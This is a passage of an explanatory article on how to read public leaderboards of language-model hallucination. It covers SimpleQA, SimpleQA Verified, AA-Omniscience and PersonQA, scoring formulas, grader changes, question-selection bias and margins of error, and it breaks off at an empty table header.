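# Are language models hallucinating less? How to read trends in public leaderboards

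## What does a hallucination leaderboard count?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their replies sometimes contain invented material, usually called hallucination, such as a birth date that no record supports or a claim in a summary that appears nowhere in the original document. Developers release new models every few months. To find out whether each generation hallucinates less than the last, people often turn to public leaderboards, which are web pages that rank models by their scores on a fixed test.

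A leaderboard reduces thousands of replies to one or two numbers. Its makers have to decide which replies count as hallucinations and what to divide that count by, and both choices vary between leaderboards. These choices can reverse the order of two models even when their replies stay the same.

### True of the world, or true to the source

Factuality is whether a model's answers are true of the world, tested without a source text. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known factuality test, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer is Michio Sugeno, so a model that names anyone else has made a factuality error.

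Faithfulness is whether the source text given to the model supports its answer or summary. A true statement can be unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, a passage states that water has a smell, and the model writes that water is odorless. This is a hallucination in the faithfulness sense because the model's task was to report the passage.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these the word should mean. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and factuality as a separate matter, while *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts failures of both kinds as hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. Suppose a model whose training data ended in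 September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was false, but under the *HalluLens* definition it is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. A test of factuality would still mark it wrong. SimpleQA mostly avoids the dispute, because Wei and colleagues included only questions whose answers do not change and which a person could have answered by the end of 2023.

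A falling hallucination rate on a summarization leaderboard is evidence about how models handle a text they are given, but it provides little evidence about what they do when they rely on memory alone.

Question tests need a reference answer for every question, and some of those answers are bad. Wei and colleagues estimate the error rate in SimpleQA at around 3%. Invented-name tests need no reference answers. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined pieces of the names of real terms, events and works into more than 60,000 new names, such as an imaginary conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that occurs in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then asked models what the remaining names mean or when the things they stand for began. Any detail a model supplies is fabricated, so scoring only requires checking whether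 the model declined.

Questions about invented names measure fabrication more cleanly, since a wrong answer to an ordinary question may only repeat somebody else's mistake. But a model that declined every question, including those about real things, would get a perfect score. Jung and Gonen did find that the models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline relatively often on real ones.

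### How a reply gets its label

On the question tests, a second language model, the grader, receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct, wrong or not attempted. Wei and colleagues give the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" is not attempted. A model declines when it replies that it does not know or gives no answer. Papers often call this abstention.

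Some graders have a fourth label, for partly correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "28.0" as wrong and "25" as partly correct, because "25" is accurate but at the wrong level of detail.

Graders do well on clear cases. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the labels. Bang and colleagues checked the grader for their own short-question test and found it right about 97% of the time on whether a model had declined and about 96% on whether an answer was correct. Borderline replies are more of a problem because their labels depend on the grader's instructions, which change. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, a reply that offers three candidate answers and settles on none counts as "wrong". Under the revised instructions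 in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test, it counts as "not attempted", so a model that often hedges would appear to hallucinate less after the revision.

Numerical answers have the same problem. Haas and colleagues replaced exact figures with acceptable ranges, so 8,333 United Nations volunteers became a correct answer where the reference figure is 8,282. That change alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, a difference at least as large as some gaps between model generations.

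### From labels to scores

On a test of *N* questions, a model answers *c* correctly, gets *w* wrong and declines *d*, so *N* = *c* + *w* + *d*. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. The older model gets 50 right and 45 wrong and declines 5. The newer one gets 40 right and 20 wrong and declines 40.

| Measure | Formula | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 50% | 40% | worse |
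| Answer rate | (*c* + *w*) / *N* | 95% | 60% | neither |
| Wrong-answer share | *w* / *N* | 45% | 20% | better |
| Correct given attempted | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 52.6% | 66.7% | better |
| F-score | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*w* + *d*) | 51.3 | 50.0 | slightly worse |
| Conditional hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *d*) | 90% | 33% | better |
| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N* | +5 | +20 | better |

(The F-score in the table is on a scale of 0 to 100. Where a grader also uses "partly correct", those replies count towards *N* and towards the denominator of the conditional hallucination rate. They add nothing to the net score and take nothing from it.)

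The newer model can correctly be called either worse or better than the older one, because it gave 10 fewer correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones. Which description matters more depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Wei and colleagues describe scores that make this explicit by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining, and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. In the example, the newer model scores higher whenever the penalty is above 0.4. A pub quiz has a penalty of 0, so the older model is preferable there. For questions about drug doses, the penalty is surely far above 0.4. The net score uses a penalty of 1. Wei and colleagues also mention a penalty of 9, under which at least 90% of a model's attempted answers must be right to avoid a negative score. None of the models they tested in 2024 reached that level.

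The F-score needs more explanation because it changes so little here while wrong answers fall by more than half. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct-given-attempted, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Wei and colleagues proposed it for SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues kept it. When a model guesses instead of declining a question, the denominator in the table grows by 1, and the numerator grows by 2 if the guess is right. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half of the current F-score. A model at 50 gains from guesses that are right only slightly more than one time in four. Wei and colleagues make the weaker point that guessing always raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, and credit the researcher Adam Kalai with it. Any guess that might be right raises expected accuracy,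 while the expected net score rises only if the guess has better than even odds.

The net score can also favor models that decline too often. A model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to declining everything; the lowest answer rate was 42%.

The conditional hallucination rate is the easiest of these measures to misread. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a "hallucination rate" of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The 81% is a share of the 61% of questions that GPT-5 failed to get right, not of all its answers, and it comes to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Because the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, it can rise while wrong answers become rarer. If a model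 goes from 50 correct, 25 wrong and 25 declined to 75 correct, 20 wrong and 5 declined, it gives fewer wrong answers, but its conditional rate rises from 50% to 80%.

Other papers use the same name for different quantities. Bang and colleagues define "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by attempted answers, while Jung and Gonen define it as the share of replies in which the model did not decline. These definitions can produce very different rates. On the short-question test of Bang and colleagues, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) declined 4% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 45% by their definition. The formula of Jackson and colleagues gives a rate of 91% for the same replies.

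The pattern in the invented example also appears in real data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. Accuracy fell by 2 points, while the net score rose from −51 to −4. In this case the F-score also rose, from about 24 to about 30, because wrong answers fell much more than correct ones. Which way each measure leans can change from one comparison to the next, so readers need all three underlying percentages. A leaderboard that publishes only one score leaves out most of that information.

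### What a trend claim requires

A claim that newer models hallucinate less than older ones requires scores from tests in which only the model differs, with the same questions, prompt, grader, settings and kind of access. A change to the questions, prompt or grader is a series break, and scores from before and after it are not directly comparable.

The most visible breaks in a leaderboard's scores come from changes to its questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test by Jackson and colleagues, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, attributes the drop to the new question set, not to a decline in the models. A reader who compared a 2025 score with one from the new version could easily mistake the drop for a real decline.

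Even a fixed set of questions can distort a trend, because of how the questions were chosen. Wei and colleagues kept a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. When Haas and colleagues thinned out the set for SimpleQA Verified, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. This lowers the scores of the models used for filtering. GPT-4o's F-score is 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, while the score of o4-mini, which was not used for filtering, is 2.9 points higher. A trend line that starts at GPT-4o therefore probably starts a little too low and looks a little too steep.

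Leaderboards can give models opposite instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its own run of Haas and colleagues' *SimpleQA Verified*, now tells models that a wrong guess carries no penalty. It added that instruction on 27 August 2026 and retired the scores it had measured without it, which is the proper way to handle a break in a data series.

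"Settings" include how much computation a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5 at its high and its minimal setting as separate entries, so a score for "GPT-5" means little without knowing the setting. Access also matters. Most question tests use the raw model, which a program calls through the developer's interface (API) with no search tool or product instructions. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so scores with and without search belong in separate series.

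Comparisons over time should also be between models of similar size. Developers sell large and small models at the same time, and in the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 38%, compared with 9% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Comparing an old large model with a new small one can therefore show an apparent decline in accuracy that is due only to size.

Even with all of this in place, a score depends partly on chance. The questions on a test are a sample of those that could have been asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a score that is a simple proportion *p* of *n* questions, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A model with 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 /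 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, and a margin of about 3 points either way. The net score is noisier because each question can raise or lower it. The older model in the worked example would have a margin of about 6 points on a 1,000-question test.

A trend is a difference between two scores, and both scores have error. If two models' scores each have a margin of error of 3.1 points, the gap between them has a margin of about 4.4. The worked example has only 100 questions, so the fall in accuracy from 50% to 40% has a margin of about 14 points and might well be luck. The fall in the wrong-answer share from 45% to 20% has a margin of about 12 or 13 points and is very probably real. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, both changes would be well outside their margins.

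Miller points out that the comparison can be more precise when both models answered the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and comparing scores question by question removes that shared part of the noise. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the 4.4 points shrink to about 3.1. This method requires the results for each question, which a table of final scores does not contain.

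Questions that come in related groups need the opposite correction. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions in the original SimpleQA about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that has learned one good list of Colombian towns may get many of them right together, so they carry less information than 119 unrelated questions, and the simple formula makes the margin of error too narrow. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one given by the simple formula.

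## What do short factual question tests show across model generations?

OpenAI published SimpleQA in late 2024, and Google released a shortened version, SimpleQA Verified, in September 2025. Developers still use the shortened version. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on the continual training of large models, lists it among its factuality tests. Together the two tests cover about two years of models. They show a trend, but it is much clearer for Google's largest models than for OpenAI's. Anthropic's results are hard to read as a trend.

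### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Human annotators wrote the questions, each with a reference answer and a link to a web page that supported it. A second annotator answered every question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed and together cited at least two different websites. Each question had to have exactly one answer. For example, an annotator had to ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, rather than where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to "where".

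The estimated error rate of about 3% comes from a third round, in which another annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were the annotator's, and 28 came from flaws in the test itself. For example, one question asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition had shown it in two different years. A model with perfect knowledge would therefore probably score around 97%.

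The facts are obscure, but most are easy to find. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and nearly a third of the answers are dates. So the test mainly measures whether a model has retained rare details from text it very likely saw in training.

Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short factual answers also do well on long ones. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that they often do not. They used 600 queries to test 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both on their own and as parts of a longer request. The short and long answers disagreed systematically. For example, a model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in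 the long answer, and correct answers tended to follow correct ones, as wrong answers did wrong ones. A rising SimpleQA score is therefore weak evidence that models are making fewer factual errors in essays and reports.

### What Google changed

Haas and colleagues cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in several steps and at each step recorded the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time.

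| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions sourced from sites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
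| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that were too easy | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The balancing step mostly affected dates, which fell from 33% of the answers to 22%. A model that is unusually bad at dates would score higher after this change without any improvement in its factual recall.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score ended half a point from where it started, but only because two larger changes nearly canceled out. Correcting the answers and accepting ranges added 4.4 points. The last step removed 73 questions that all of the reference models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had answered correctly, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. Removing these questions also widens the gap between any two later models that would get all 73 right. They still differ by the same number of questions, but out of 1,000 instead of 1,073, so the gap grows by 7% and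 a lead of 10 points becomes 10.7.

Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions. To find weak spots, they had the old grader mark each reply ten times at a setting that makes its output more random, then read the replies whose labels varied most. Some were long replies with details nobody had asked for, and others were claims that the information did not exist. The new instructions limit grading to the part of a reply that answers the question and include more examples of evasive replies that count as "not attempted".

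The revision hardly changed the ranking. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both question sets with the same grader and published the score differences, which let us reconstruct the old ranking. Nine models kept their rank and two neighboring pairs swapped places, with DeepSeek R1 moving ahead of Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini moving ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. The average score fell by about a third of a point. Besides GPT-4o and o4-mini, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had statistically significant score changes, losing 4.4 and 4.0 points.

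### Three families of models

The table below combines results from Wei and colleagues, Haas and colleagues, and three company publications: OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (February 2025), OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), and Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model before release. Where a source gives only two of the three shares, the third is the remainder. Rows from different versions of the test are not directly comparable.

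| Model | Test and date of results | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | SimpleQA, Feb 2025 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| o1 | SimpleQA, Apr 2025 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | SimpleQA, Apr 2025 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o3 | Verified, Sep 2025 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | Verified, Sep 2025 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified, Sep 2025 | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
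| Gemini 3 Pro | Verified, Dec 2025 | 72.1% | at most 27.9% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SimpleQA, Nov 2024 | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified, Sep 2025 | 12.5% | 21.4% | 66.1% |

Google's result is the simplest to interpret. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. (Its figure for the older model is 0.8 points below the one from September, well within the noise of a 1,000-question test.) The announcement does not split the remaining 27.9% into wrong answers and declined questions, but the share of wrong answers fell either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 1% of the questions and answered about 44% wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro cannot have answered more than 27.9% wrong even if it never declined. That is a fall of at least 15 points,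 with a margin of error of about 4.

The trend in OpenAI's results depends on which models count as successive generations. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, correct answers rose by 24 points and wrong answers fell by nearly as much. o3, released two months later, scored 13 points lower than GPT-4.5 on correct answers. The two models belong to different lines of development, so this drop is not a decline from one generation to the next. GPT-4.5 came from larger-scale pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* links such scaling to fewer hallucinations. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length before it answers, which may help with a calculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

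The fairer comparison for o3 is with gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* names as its successor. This is also the version OpenAI offers through its API, which Haas and colleagues used. Accuracy was flat, at 51.6% for o3 and 50.9% for GPT-5. The share of wrong answers fell by 4 points, just within the margin of error of about 4.4 points for comparing two separate scores. On this evidence, OpenAI's main reasoning line made little or no progress on short factual questions between April and August 2025. Its small models changed far more, mostly because the newer one declined to answer much more often.

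The largest set of 2026 scores run under one method comes from Epoch AI, which tests models itself instead of copying Google's official leaderboard on Kaggle. Epoch reports accuracy instead of Google's F-score, and since August 2026 it has told models to guess, so its scores are not a continuation of Google's. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a score of 74% for that model, which Google released in February 2026, and 47% for a model Anthropic released the same month. The best score in late 2026 was 94%. Models hardly ever decline to answer in this test, and 94% accuracy leaves at most 6% wrong answers, compared with more than 40% for every leading model a year earlier.

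This large improvement may not reflect knowledge alone, because the questions have been public since 2024. Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, one of the models it ran on the test by Haas and colleagues, was trained on them. A score of 94% also leaves little room to measure further progress.

Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models went from declining most questions to answering most of them, and then back. Claude 3 Sonnet declined three out of four questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about one in three, and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 declined two out of three. Its result comes from the revised test, but subtracting the published difference between the two versions gives it an F-score of 23.1 on the original questions, 12 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new grader probably didn't cause the drop, since GPT-4o scored 38.4 on the original questions in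 both papers. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore did much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by F-score, but its share of wrong answers was lower, at 21% compared with 36%. Neither measure shows whether the newer model could answer fewer questions correctly or just declined more of the ones it could.

Frequent declining would be more useful if models declined mainly the questions they would get wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 answered only 36% of the questions, and 54.1% of those answers were correct. GPT-5 answered 95%, and 53.8% of its answers were correct. Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers in total, but each answer it gave was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5. Wei and colleagues found a related problem in 2024 when they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers with higher stated confidence were correct more often, but every model's stated confidence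 was higher than its accuracy.

### PersonQA and the o3 reversal

The best-known evidence that hallucination can get worse comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. News coverage concluded that the newest models invented about twice as much as the old one. OpenAI had also published accuracy figures, which considerably change how these rates should be interpreted. The table also includes results from two months earlier, taken from the article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

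| Model | Reported | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o1 | Feb 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| o1 | Apr 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | Apr 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI says the hallucination rate measures how often the model hallucinated, but gives no formula. If it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, o1 answered 63% of the questions and declined the rest, while o3 answered 92%. On net, o3 then gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If the rate is instead a share of attempted answers, o1 answered about 56% of the questions and o3 about 88%. Either way, o3 attempted many more questions than o1, which matches OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones.

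Whether o3 was worse than o1 then depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On the first reading, the net score fell from +31 to +26, while the F-score rose from about 58 to about 61. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.7 of the credit for a correct one. For most uses, a false claim about a real person surely deserves a larger penalty than that, so the headlines were partly right. But they described o3 as knowing less or inventing more on every question, and its higher accuracy is evidence against that. The change on SimpleQA was similar but smaller, with o3 getting 2 points more right than o1 and 7 points more wrong.

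The o4-mini model did worse than o1 on both measures, with lower accuracy and a higher hallucination rate. OpenAI says it expected this because o4-mini is a small model, and small models know less about the world. The gap between o4-mini and o1 therefore mostly reflects their difference in size.

The o1 baseline is also unreliable. Between February and April, o1's accuracy on PersonQA fell by 8 points and its hallucination rate fell by 4. OpenAI notes in the April card that its figures for models already in use come from their latest versions, which may differ from those at launch. Using the February figures for o1, o3's hallucination rate was 13 points higher than o1's, instead of 17. GPT-4.5, released before o3, had a hallucination rate of 19% and far higher accuracy than either model, so comparing o1 with GPT-4.5 would have shown no reversal.

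Nobody outside OpenAI can check much of this. The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. He found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines (Willison, 2025). Outsiders can't calculate a margin of error without the number of questions, although a change of 17 points would be hard to explain by chance unless the test were very small.

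There are few later PersonQA results. When OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, Gadget Review's *OpenAI's "Open" AI Models Drop After Six Years of Silence* reported hallucination rates of 49% to 53% for them, compared with 16% for o1. The 16% matches the April figure, so these are probably PersonQA results. They don't continue the o1 and o3 series, though, because the smaller open model can run on a laptop.

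By the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI was publishing a different kind of figure, based on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, the share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI may still have been using PersonQA, but the two sets of figures can't be read as one trend, because the 33% rate came from questions meant to provoke hallucinations and the 6% rate came from everyday prompts.

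### Questions that older models failed

SimpleQA kept only questions that drew at least one wrong answer in four replies from older OpenAI models. If the four replies were independent, a question that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of answering correctly on each try would be kept 94% of the time, while one it had a 95% chance of answering correctly would be kept only 19% of the time. The rule therefore removed mostly questions that GPT-4 reliably got right, and left in questions that another company's model, with somewhat different training data, might reliably get right. This lowers the scores of GPT-4 and its close relatives relative to other models, which accounts for part of any later model's lead over them.

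Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Claude models, which were not used to select the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the questions were hard for other models too. This rules out a test that is hard only for OpenAI's models, but the selection could still have put those models at a smaller disadvantage. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 39%. That gap could come from this disadvantage, or from Claude declining a third of the questions, presumably including many of the hardest.

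SimpleQA Verified allows a better test, because GPT-4o was one of the models that Haas and colleagues selected against. If the selection matters, GPT-4o should trail newer models by more on the revised questions than on the original ones, and it does. Its F-score is 2.5 points below that of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, on the original test and 5.0 points below on the revised one. The gap with GPT-5 grows from 12.1 points to 17.4. Both comparisons use the same models and grader, so close to a third of the apparent progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified comes from the change of questions. The remaining 12 points may still include some of the handicap from the original selection, but there is no unfiltered version of SimpleQA to measure it with.

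We can't attribute all of those 5 points to the selection, because Haas and colleagues also corrected answers, rebalanced topics and removed about 800 questions to respect website owners' wishes. Any of these steps could have lowered GPT-4o's score more than GPT-5's. They also published scores on both versions for only one of their three reference models, GPT-4o.

The selection may also have lowered the scores of models related to those it targeted. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had no role in the selection, yet each lost at least 4 points, more than GPT-4o did, most likely because they share gaps in knowledge with their predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If so, the selection could hide progress within the Claude family while exaggerating progress at OpenAI. Google's models show little sign of this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relative of Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, which could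 be due to chance.

None of this casts much doubt on the largest gains. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 24 points on the original questions, and the known effect of selection is only a few points. Selection is even less of a concern for the gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, because neither model was used to choose the questions and the older one scored half a point higher on the revised test than on the original. Google DeepMind also tested both models on FACTS Parametric, a separate set of 2,104 trivia questions answered without web search. The error rate fell by 35% on that test, while the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 39% on SimpleQA Verified. If the choice of questions had produced most of the gain, two different sets of questions would be unlikely to show such similar improvements.

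## What do indices that penalize wrong answers show?

Unlike SimpleQA, the AA-Omniscience test (Jackson et al., November 2025) ranks models by net score, deducting a point for each wrong answer. By this measure, the leading models improved greatly over the next eleven months. The leaderboard's conditional hallucination rate is a poorer guide to the trend.

### How AA-Omniscience works

An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised all 6,000 questions, and people reviewed the results. The agent took facts from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and turned each into a question with a single short answer, such as a name, a number or a date. It then repaired or discarded questions that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several right answers,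 so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the day the documentation for the programming language Python 3.13 last changed.

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that rely on precise facts and together account for 44% of US wages. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, such as which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

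Fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became public in 2025, so a newer model gains little just from having more recent training data. This helps when measuring trends, but other features are less helpful. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing of the questions may suit GPT-5 and its relatives. They also tested every question on models from many companies to make sure that the set was hard, which probably puts those models at a slight disadvantage to later ones, as the selection for SimpleQA did. They do not estimate how many reference answers are wrong.

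The prompt given to each model includes the topic, an instruction to give only the answer, and a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. It does not include the scoring rule, so a model lacks the information to determine that it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. Its instructions are strict about identifiers, so "1.5" is wrong if the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software package. They are less consistent about quantities. Under one rule, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but a later example marks "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28. Such a reply could earn a point or nothing, depending on which instruction the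 grader follows.

Jackson and colleagues penalize wrong answers because they think counting only correct ones encourages developers to build models that guess. They concede that deducting a full point, as much as a correct answer earns, may be harsh, and suggest deducting 0.5 in a future version. A model that answers every question and gets half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

### How the three published numbers fit together

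The leaderboard gives accuracy, the conditional hallucination rate and the net score, and any two of them determine the third. Let *A* be accuracy and *H* the conditional rate, both as fractions. The replies that are not correct make up 1 − *A* of the total, so wrong answers make up *H*(1 − *A*). Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives

net score = 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)]

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a conditional rate of 48%. The formula gives 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.64 = 0.053, or 5.3 points. The published score is 4.8, and rounding in the two inputs accounts for the difference.

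The same relation gives the share of wrong answers as accuracy minus net score. For Claude 4.1 Opus that is 36 − 4.8, or about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Jackson and colleagues run each model once. In ten repeated runs of a sample of models, the standard deviation of the score was below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.005 would be half a point on the published scale. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. With 6,000 questions, the 95% margin for the leading models is about 2 points either way.

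### The record from November 2025 to October 2026

| Date | Version | Leading net scores |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 |
| Late 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro 13, Claude 4.1 Opus 4.8 |
| Early 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 33, Gemini 3 Pro 16, Claude Opus 4.6 14 |
| Spring 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 33, Claude Opus 4.7 26, GPT-5.5 20 |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra 44, Claude Fable 5.1 43 |
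| October 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 |

The first row comes from the launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues, and the second from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The next three come from saved copies of the leaderboard, which have no reliable date. Each copy can be dated roughly by its newest models and by the version it lists of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests). The early-2026 copy from Jackson and colleagues includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and lists index version 4.0. A later copy of theirs lists the same version but adds GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two copies include GPT-6 Astra, one with index version 4.2 and one with 4.3, and they have the same leaders. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis.

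At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. On the early-2026 copy, the formula gives a positive score for 16 of more than 200 entries, though some entries are the same model at different settings. Several of the 16 are less than a point above zero. The top scores therefore improved much faster than scores across the field.

Scores on version 1 changed over time even for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 when it came out and 16 on the early-2026 copy, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 56%. The accuracy of Grok 4 and GPT-5 also rose, from 39% to about 41%. Corrected questions or a change in grading could explain these increases, but better models could not, since the models are the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a further update that included AA-Omniscience, and said that more robust grading had slightly raised scores on its overall index. The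 3-point change in Gemini 3 Pro's score is small compared with the rise from 4.8 to 44, but it is as large as some gaps between neighboring models.

Comparisons within a single copy are safer. The table below uses the early-2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues, with the wrong-answer share calculated from the formula. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Conditional rate | Net score |
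|---|---|---|---|---|---|
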